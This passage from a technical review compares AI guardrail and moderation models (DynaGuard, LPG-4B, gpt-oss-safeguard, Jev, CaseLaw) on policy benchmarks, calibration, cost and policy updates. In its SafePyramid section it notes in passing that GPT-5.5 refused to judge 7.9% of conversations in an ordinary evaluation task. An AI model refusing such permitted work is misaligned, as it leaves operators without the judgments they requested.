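Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 0.269 and an accuracy of 63.1% on a version of DynaBench that the team had altered, which gives 7 correct flags per 100 examples. Multiplying this by 64% gives a rough estimate of how often it would get both versions of an example right:

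| | Correct flags per 100 examples | Changed to "safe" after the deletion | Estimated number right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 64% | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 21 | 82% | 18 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 18 | 36% | 7 |

On this estimate, DynaGuard-8B is slightly ahead of Qwen3-4B, so the probe is weak evidence that training did harm. Qwen3-4B with reasoning is well ahead of both. Letting a small general model reason seems to have helped more here than training a larger one on policies.

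Another result from Li and colleagues is evidence against the idea that DynaGuard-8B ignores its policy. When they deleted all the rules, every model's F1 fell below 6% because the models almost stopped flagging. A model that relied only on its own idea of harm would have kept flagging. Perhaps DynaGuard-8B has learned to look for violations whenever the prompt contains rules, but often matches the conversation to the wrong rule.

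The team also changed the order of the rules, which should not affect the verdicts. On GuardSet-X, another set of examples with policies, this lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B fell from 75.6% to 72.8%, and its reasoning version barely changed. DynaGuard-8B dropped the most, but it was still more accurate than plain Qwen3-4B and gave more consistent verdicts across the different orders (87% against 80%).

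### Training a model to find the right rule

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to avoid these failures, producing LPG-4B (for Latent Policy Guardrail). Each training example comes with a new selection of rules in random order, so the same list almost never appears twice. The list always includes any rule that the content violates, and some lists mix in rules from other datasets. The model also has to name the violated rule, for example by answering "unsafe, policy 3", so detecting that something is wrong is not enough.

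LPG-4B's most unusual feature is that it reasons in ten steps that produce no text, which avoids the delay of writing out its reasoning. At each step, a small additional network turns the numbers in the main network's last layer into the next input. Four of the steps are meant to work out what the user intends, and six to work out which rules are relevant.

The training gives these steps content by using explanations of the correct verdicts written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. It pushes the network's activations at the start of the verdict towards those that appear there after a full written explanation. Without this part of the training, accuracy on GuardSet-X fell by nearly 20 points.

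The team doesn't report how often LPG-4B changes its verdict after a deletion. The closest substitute is its accuracy on the altered DynaBench, in which Li and colleagues reordered the rules in half of the examples and deleted the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe ones:

| Accuracy | Original DynaBench | Altered DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 67.4% | 65.0% |
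| DynaGuard-4B | 71.8% | 59.5% |
| LPG-4B | 73.9% | 72.2% |

Qwen3-4B improved when the test changed, which is another effect of answering "safe" too readily. The deletions made "safe" the correct answer for some of the violations it had missed. DynaGuard-4B, which is the same size, fell by 12 points, from well above Qwen3-4B to below it. Part of that fall occurred because DynaGuard-4B flags more conversations, so more of its correct answers became wrong when labels changed to "safe". The rest probably reflects what it had learned about the original form of DynaBench, which was part of its training.

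LPG-4B lost less than two points. A version trained on the same data but without the ten steps scored 68.1% on the altered test. Of LPG-4B's nine-point lead over Qwen3-4B, the data therefore accounts for about five points and the steps for about four. But the training data included 13,500 DynaBench examples and shuffled lists of rules, so neither the rules nor the reordering was entirely unfamiliar to the model.

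### Benchmarks left out of training

Li and colleagues also used three benchmarks that were not in LPG-4B's training data:

| F1 | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 86.3 | 81.1 | 77.0 |
| LPG-4B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 80.9 | 87.8 |

HarmBench and WildGuardTest are general safety benchmarks without written policies, so the team made rules from the benchmarks' harm categories and presented them in lists of 4 to 10, as in LPG-4B's training. HarmBench consists of 320 harmful behaviours, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score. WildGuardTest also has harmless examples, and LPG-4B led Qwen3-4B by only five points on it.

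PolicyGuardBench is a better test of unfamiliar rules. Wen, Mo and colleagues built it from records of AI agents using websites (*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, 2026). Each of its roughly 60,000 examples pairs one record with one rule, such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". Some violations result only from several actions together. For instance, an agent with a $200 budget might add items to the basket that each cost less than $200 but together cost more.

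LPG-4B scored 24 points higher on this benchmark than Qwen3-4B, the model it was made from. The comparison is therefore fair, and it is good evidence that training can help with unfamiliar policies, at least for a small model judging one rule at a time. Some of the gain may again come from flagging more examples. About 42% of the examples are violations, so a program that flagged every example would have an F1 of 59.6, which is higher than Qwen3-4B's. LPG-4B and DynaGuard-4B scored far above 59.6, so they must also have become better at telling violations from permitted actions. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, still scored ten points higher than both.

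Wen and colleagues found a similar effect of size. General models with around 70 billion parameters were more than 88% accurate, while those with 3 to 8 billion reached 61 to 69%. Fixed-taxonomy models again did badly, and Llama Guard 3 and 4 often labelled clear violations as safe. A language model made most of the benchmark's labels, and when people relabelled 287 examples, they agreed with the originals 89.8% of the time, so small differences between models near 90% accuracy mean little.

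### SafePyramid

Real policies have many rules, and some of them change the effect of others. Zhang, He and colleagues, at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, built SafePyramid to test this. It has 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. At level 0, the model can judge every rule separately. Level 1 adds exceptions and conditions. This is how the types of rule work in one conversation about collecting information on a named person:

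| Level | Type of rule | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decisive | Guidance on using the person's public posts must state that it is general information and not legal advice. | The chatbot leaves this out, so it violates the rule. |
| 0 | Distractor | The chatbot must not recommend publishing exact coordinates or routine movements. | The conversation is about location data, but the chatbot makes no such recommendation. |
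| 1 | Exception | If the user is under pressure from a deadline and an editor, another rule no longer applies, but the chatbot must tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers approve. | The chatbot doesn't do so. It violates the exception instead of the original rule. |
| 1 | Conditional | If the user describes the work as research and asks about location data, written consent is necessary. | The chatbot violates a rule that it would otherwise have followed. |

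Level 2 has the same types of rule but states them in terms from a fictional framework, which the policy defines. A level 2 policy for the invented neighbourhood forum might define "lantern goods" as anything people take to treat an illness, then forbid members to "pass on" lantern goods unless they are "open-shelf". To apply that rule, a model has to use the policy's definitions rather than its general idea of which medicines are dangerous.

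The model must list every rule the chatbot violated, about six per conversation. An exact match requires the entire list to be right. Zhang and colleagues also report a broader matching measure that averages four levels of strictness. If the chatbot violated six rules, a list that misses one and wrongly adds another gets half marks on this broader measure.

| | Exact match, level 0 | Exact match, level 1 | Exact match, level 2 | Broader measure, average |
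|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole policy at once* | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% | 52.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 23.6 |
| *One rule at a time* | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% | 55.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% | 52.4 |

A model can judge most rules correctly and still get a low exact-match score, because one mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. The policies have 16 rules on average at level 0, 29 at level 1 and 33 at level 2. If the mistakes are independent, GPT-5.5's scores correspond to an accuracy per rule of about 96% at levels 0 and 1, and 94% at level 2. The drop in its exact-match score from level 0 to level 1 could come entirely from the greater number of rules. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the same calculation gives 94%, 87% and 83%, so exceptions and conditions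 did make it less accurate.

Judging one rule at a time removed most of this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a single rule and the relevant parts of the policy, asked whether the chatbot had violated the rule, and then combined the answers. On the broader measure, the average for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b rose from 23.6 to 52.4, close to GPT-5.5's 55.5. Nearly all of its difficulty at level 1 must therefore have come from finding and combining the relevant rules in a long policy. The method handles part of that task by selecting the context in advance, so an operator would have to organise the policy in the same way to get the benefit. GPT-5.5 gained little overall, improving at level 1 but doing slightly worse at the other two levels.

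Even when applying one rule at a time, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had an exact match on only 8.0% of the level 2 conversations, compared with 42.3% at level 1. Organising the policy evidently doesn't make up for unfamiliar concepts. More reasoning helps to some extent. With the whole policy in the prompt, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high added 14.5 points on the broader measure at level 2, 5.5 at level 1 and very little at level 0.

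A model that accepts any policy can still do poorly on a new one. DynaGuard-8B averaged 6.5 on the broader measure when it judged one rule at a time. At level 0, where the rules don't interact, it scored 17.1, compared with 65.3 for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. Its training on DynaBench's rules seems to have carried over poorly to these rules, although its smaller size must account for some of the difference.

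The mistakes also changed with the level. At level 0, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had used it or whether the chatbot had rejected the idea. At level 1, the most common mistake was applying an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, even though the rest of the context ruled it out. In one level 2 case, GPT-5.5 listed the conditional rules as violations instead of using them to decide whether the chatbot had violated other rules. It had handled the same kind of rule correctly when it was written in ordinary language.

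Some of the remaining gap may be due to the benchmark. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of three models decided the labels. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the sample they reviewed, but nobody has measured how well people do on the full task. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a perfect reader would match the complete list only about 85% of the time at level 0 and 72% at level 2. A different model wrote each level's policies, so the levels may differ in style as well as difficulty. The scores exclude conversations that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b.

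The gap between gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and GPT-5.5 can't be attributed to fine-tuning, because GPT-5.5 is newer and had different general training. Zhang and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-120b, the base model of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. In OpenAI's own test with several policies in the prompt, fine-tuning improved gpt-oss-120b considerably. Running the base model on SafePyramid would show whether that improvement extends to policies with exceptions and unfamiliar concepts, or whether the base model already had the same trouble with them.

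## Scores, running cost and changes of policy

A graded score lets an operator choose the balance between precision and recall, which a yes-or-no verdict fixes. A platform might automatically remove posts that score above 0.98, send those between 0.6 and 0.98 to human reviewers, and leave the rest alone. If the reviewers fall behind, it can raise the lower limit for a week without changing the model or the policy.

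### Scores from the label token

The *label token* is the token that states the verdict, such as "Yes" or "1". A model that answers immediately already computes a probability for this token, which can serve as the score, as in ShieldGemma.

A useful score ranks violations above harmless posts. Ideally it is also *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are right. An operator with some labelled posts can often correct poor calibration by rescaling the scores. Poor ranking is harder to fix, and rescaling cannot separate two posts with the same score.

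Researchers measure calibration by sorting verdicts into groups of similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of verdicts in group m and n is the total. Suppose a model gives half its verdicts with 95% confidence and is right on 90% of them, and gives the other half with 70% confidence and is right on 60%. Its ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 percentage points.

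### How reasoning distorts the score

A model that reasons first has usually reached its conclusion before it produces the label token, so the token only repeats that conclusion. Suppose a model writes many traces about the box of antibiotics. In 70% of them it concludes that the post is a violation, and then gives the label "violation" a probability of 0.99. In the other 30% it concludes that the post is allowed, and gives "violation" a probability of 0.01. Any single run therefore produces a score of 0.99 or 0.01, which doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty about the post, and moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would not change the result.

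Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured the effect on the moderation set that Markov's team released. They trained three sizes of the general model Qwen3 on 500 of its examples and tested them on the rest. The versions with supervised fine-tuning gave the label immediately, while those trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) reasoned first:

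| | Wrong verdicts, 1.7B | ECE, 1.7B | Wrong verdicts, 4B | ECE, 4B | Wrong verdicts, 8B | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.8% | 16.2 | 25.9% | 24.3 | 18.2% | 17.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.3% | 3.5 | 12.5% | 5.3 | 11.9% | 3.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 12.2 | 11.0% | 11.0 | 11.2% | 10.7 |

In the bottom row, the calibration error almost equals the share of wrong verdicts, which happens when a model is nearly 100% confident in every verdict, right or wrong. Reinforcement learning made the verdicts more accurate but left the scores almost useless for identifying doubtful ones.

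The training method and the reasoning changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which is to blame. But Yaldiz and colleagues found that the base models were already overconfident, so reinforcement learning had no well-calibrated answers to reinforce. Their remedy, which adjusts the label token's probability directly during training, lowered the calibration error by up to nine points at about the same accuracy.

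### Meta's two remedies

Liu and colleagues ran into the same problem at Meta and tried to solve it without changing the training. One remedy is to average over several traces. If q is the prompt, with the policy and the post, and r is a reasoning trace, the probability the operator wants is

P(violation | q) = Σ P(violation | r, q) × P(r | q), summed over all possible traces r

For the antibiotics, this is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70. A model can't write every possible trace, so the operator has it write N of them and averages their scores.

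On Task 2, using the average of several traces at temperature 1 raised recall at 90% precision (the highest recall any threshold allows while precision stays at 90%) by up to 0.05. The baseline was a single trace at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. But a single trace at temperature 1 gained 0.03 over that baseline, so averaging contributed at most 0.02. The gain was 0.05 with four traces, 0.03 with eight and 0.05 with 16, which suggests that differences this small are mostly noise. Four traces cost about four times as much to generate as one.

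The other remedy is to have the model give a first decision after its reasoning, answer some smaller questions (such as whether the content includes a URL), and then give a final decision. The score comes from the final decision's label token. On Task 3, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.77 to 0.89, and recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59.

The second jump looks enormous partly because of how the measure works. Suppose 100 posts share the top score and 85 of them are violations. The highest threshold that flags anything flags all 100, at 85% precision, and lower thresholds would probably be less precise, so the operator can't reach 90%. Giving those posts even slightly different scores can let the operator catch a large share of the violations at 90% precision.

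It is less clear why a second decision should be less extreme than the first, since it comes after even more text. Perhaps the answers to the smaller questions sometimes conflict with the first decision and leave some doubt. The result comes from one task, and Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for it. But reflection adds only a short passage to each answer, so trying it takes little extra computation.

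### System One Models

A different approach is to use a model that doesn't write text, such as Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. TypeSafe AI calls it a *System One Model*, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Besides choosing from a list, Jev can place a text on a scale or give the probability that a statement is true, so an operator gets a score directly.

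TypeSafe has published some of its training method. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by its founder, Almeida (2026), describes a new architecture, a parallel sampler, and a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The method is meant to make answers with a probability of 80% right about 80% of the time, according to a conference listing, AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). TypeSafe doesn't seem to have published the training data, so it is unknown whether Jev learned from moderation labels. It is even less clear how ConvAI Innovations trained Laya, the main open-source alternative. This makes both models hard to place in a comparison of trained and untrained systems. Their developers built them to make decisions in general, and operators use them by prompting.

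Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev and Laya in October 2026. With written rules, Jev did moderately well and improved when given similar past decisions, while Laya did much worse. They also ran tests without a policy, in which the models only had to detect offensive or unsafe posts. On a set of tweets, Jev's F1 of 66.1 was about the same as the 65.7 of the best version of Detoxify, a family of trained toxicity classifiers, but Detoxify was more accurate (81.0% against 74.4%). On posts from HateXplain, Jev's F1 was 65.5 and Detoxify's was 57.0. Much of that difference came from Jev flagging more posts, since flagging every post would give an F1 of about 59 and Jev's accuracy was only 59.8%.

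Jev did better on the Bluesky posts from ModerationBench, with text descriptions in place of the images. Its accuracy was 84.0%, and adding the five most similar posts and their human labels to the prompt raised this to 86.7% and its AUC from 0.893 to 0.936. Similar examples had made general models flag too much on the same benchmark. They may have helped Jev because Mazzoni and Failla drew them from all the labelled posts, including harmless ones. The benchmark's design probably helped too. One group of its posts contains no violations and another contains 84%, so the labels of similar posts also indicate which group a post probably came from.

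Past decisions could make Laya much worse. On HateXplain, they raised the share of posts it flagged from 61% to 97%, and it then ranked posts little better than chance. Its F1 still rose from 57.3 to 59.3, but flagging every post would give about the same score.

### Deciding what people should review

Jev returns a confidence value with each choice, which summarises how concentrated its probabilities are. A platform could act automatically on confident choices and send the rest to reviewers. Mazzoni and Failla measured how this would work with a cut-off of 0.8. All the results in this table include similar past decisions in the prompt:

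| Test | Model | Right, all decisions | Share with confidence of 0.8 or more | Right, among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky posts | Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Offensive tweets | Jev | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| HateXplain | Jev | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| Reddit rules, six large communities | Jev | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| Reddit rules, full test set | Jev | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| Bluesky posts | Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |

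Human review would be useful on the Bluesky posts, where reviewers would see 28% of the posts, including about 69% of Jev's mistakes. On the full set of Reddit rules, reviewers would see 59% of the comments, and nearly a third of the automatic decisions would still be wrong. Laya's confident choices on Bluesky were slightly worse than its choices overall, so its confidence does not help identify its mistakes there.

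A confidence of 0.8 evidently means different things under different policies. Jev's probabilities were also poorly calibrated in the tests without a policy, with calibration errors of 15 points on the tweets and 33 on HateXplain. No training method could fully prevent this, because Jev had no information about where the annotators drew the line between offensive and normal. With past decisions, the errors fell to 10 and 20 points. A platform would need to choose a separate cut-off for each policy, using labelled posts from its own traffic.

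### Speed and price

The cost of a verdict depends on how much the model reads and writes. A model can process prompt tokens together, but it writes its answer one token at a time. A long policy therefore adds mostly to the price, while a reasoning trace adds to both price and delay. If the policy comes before the post in the prompt, the operator can process it once and reuse the result for every post.

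Few developers publish figures for speed or cost, and those they do publish are in different units:

| System | Work for each item | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| GLiClass, largest model | Reads the text and 128 labels together | 17.6 texts per second |
| Entailment encoder | Reads the text again for each of 128 labels | 0.5 texts per second |
| Jev | Scores a job candidate | About $0.09 per 1,000 |
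| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Scores a job candidate | About $0.76 per 1,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Reads Bluesky's policy and a post | About $10 per 1,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | Reads Bluesky's policy and a post | About $16 per 1,000 |

Almeida writes that Jev is two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than existing language models. The job-candidate figures come from a recruitment company that replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with Jev, and AI Engineer reports a saving of 88%, or a factor of about eight. Both claims could be true, because Flash Lite is already cheap. The quality of the company's shortlists didn't change significantly. However, screening candidates differs from moderation, and its inputs may be much longer or shorter than a post with a policy.

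Even less information is available for models that write a reasoning trace. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard is hard to use on all of a platform's content, but its announcement gives no figures for latency or hardware. OpenAI does report that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. Hardware is less of an obstacle for models that answer directly. In the Bluesky study, two such models needed only one chip each.

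### Cascades

At $10 per 1,000 posts, a platform with ten million posts a day would pay $100,000 a day to have a model read the policy for each one. Most of that money would go on obviously harmless posts. In a *cascade*, a small, fast classifier checks everything and passes only the suspicious posts to the slower model. OpenAI uses small classifiers this way to select posts for Safety Reasoner, with a threshold low enough that they miss very little.

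Here is an example with invented figures. Of the ten million posts, 1% are violations. The small classifier costs $0.02 per 1,000 posts. It passes on 95% of the violations and 3% of the harmless posts:

- The small classifier checks 10,000,000 posts for $200.
- It passes on 95,000 violations and 297,000 harmless posts.
- The policy-reading model checks these 392,000 posts for $3,920.

The total is $4,120, about 4% of the cost of using the large model for everything. With a lower threshold, the small classifier would pass on more of both kinds of post, so the platform can increase recall by paying for more checks.

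The effect on accuracy depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the large model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts. Used alone, it would catch 90,000 violations and raise 198,000 false alarms, with 31% precision. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the cascade catches 85,500 violations and raises only 5,940 false alarms, with 94% precision. But posts that mislead a small classifier, such as rude but harmless jokes, are likely to mislead a large one too. In the worst case, the small classifier passes on all 198,000 posts that the large model wrongly flags, and precision is no better than before. Any gain in precision therefore has to be measured, though the saving can be relied on.

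OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously in some cases, so the user gets a reply without waiting for the check. OpenAI can still step in if the check finds a violation, but someone may already have seen the content by then.

### What a change of policy costs

Platforms revise their policies often, and the cost of a revision depends on where the system stores the rules. A label-only classifier stores them in its weights, so the platform has to relabel examples and train it again. Training is usually cheaper than labeling. Liu and colleagues report processing 4,600 tokens per second on each chip when training a 7-billion-parameter model on Task 2, and their results rose most sharply at a budget of 2.4 billion tokens. At that speed, one chip would need about 145 hours, which would cost less than $500 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Labeling is more expensive because it is slow, and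 a few thousand good labels took Meta several months.

To apply a new policy with a general model or a policy-conditioned model, the operator edits the prompt, which can take minutes. The operator still needs fresh labels to check the result, because a threshold that suited the old policy may not suit the new one. The check doesn't need many labels. If 180 of 200 flagged posts are violations, the operator can estimate precision at 90%, give or take about four points.

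A cascade complicates this, because its first stage is usually a small trained classifier. If the new policy is more lenient, the classifier sends too many posts to the large model, which costs money but does no other harm. If the policy bans something new, the classifier may not send those posts to the large model at all, so the new rule is never applied to them. OpenAI's practice of launching products under strict policies and relaxing them later avoids the second, more serious problem.

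### Editing a library of past cases

A platform can also record its policy as a library of decided cases. Mazzoni and Failla's results suggest that cases can convey much of a policy without its text. For Facebook's hate-speech rules, they gave Jev five similar past decisions, with the names of the rules replaced by arbitrary codes. Jev gave exactly the right outcome for 52.5% of sentences, compared with 51.6% when it also had all the written rules. But it identified the right rule for only 40.7% of violations without the written rules, compared with 54.3% with them.

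*Case as Judge*, a November 2026 paper from Xiaohongshu, takes this idea further with a system called CaseLaw, in which no model reads the policy at all. It classifies a post in four steps:

1. A model called NoteCap turns the post into a structured summary. It keeps six to eight suspicious passages word for word and adds the topic, the type of expression and the main claim.
2. An encoder turns the summary into a list of numbers.
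3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each case votes for its own label, but only if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case. The label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

Suppose the neighbourhood forum used this system to judge the antibiotics post. Nine of the 16 retrieved cases reach their thresholds, and the vote is six to three for "violation". When the forum decides to allow gifts of unopened medicine, its moderators relabel the old cases that the new exception covers, without retraining a model or editing a prompt. Five of the six votes for "violation" change, so the post is now allowed by eight votes to one.

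The researchers tested CaseLaw on posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. The policy change added four exemptions, such as one for factual posts about a specific person that don't generalise to a whole gender. This changed the labels of a fifth of the posts. The table gives recall averaged over the four levels:

| | Original policy | After the change |
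|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Prompting with a fixed library of examples | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuning with retrieved examples (Class-RAG) | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

CaseLaw lost about one point, while fine-tuning lost eleven. However, a fine-tuned model that nobody had updated would be expected to lose close to eleven points. It would still be right on about 77% of the posts whose labels stayed the same. Those posts are four-fifths of the total, so it would be right on 61% of all posts, plus a few where an old mistake happened to match the new label. The result is therefore good evidence that an updated library beats an outdated model, but weak evidence that it would beat a model retrained on the same new labels. CaseLaw's seven-point lead under the original policy is a fairer measure of its advantage over fine-tuning.

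The zero-shot result is low under both policies. The prompted model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is not among the strongest general models, and the levels depend on fine distinctions, such as whether a controversial opinion is "restrained in tone". Editing the prompt is the cheapest update in the table, but here the resulting system would have been wrong about half the time.

CaseLaw can be updated without training, but if a policy change affects a fifth of a 40,000-case library, moderators have to find and relabel about 8,000 cases. The new labels already existed in the experiment. At 300 expert labels a week, roughly the pace at Meta, the work would take about half a year. A platform could have a language model find the affected cases, but the quality of the update would then be limited by how well that model interprets the new policy.

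The library also has to be large. With label proportions held constant, macro F1 was 64.0 with 1,000 cases, 72.3 with 5,000, 78.4 with 20,000 and 83.8 with 40,000. CaseLaw therefore needed roughly 20,000 cases to match the fine-tuned model, which was trained on 40,000 examples. It also has a running cost, because NoteCap has to write a summary of each post, including a main claim of 150 to 200 words, before the search can begin.

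A library that collected every decision would soon get worse. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, macro F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.3, and it fell almost as far when three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates. Real traffic is mostly harmless and repetitive, so a platform has to select the cases it adds. Xiaohongshu's researchers keep new decisions in a separate log and add a batch to the library only if moderators agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sample. A change of policy can also unbalance the library, because each new exemption moves cases from the riskier levels to the safer ones.
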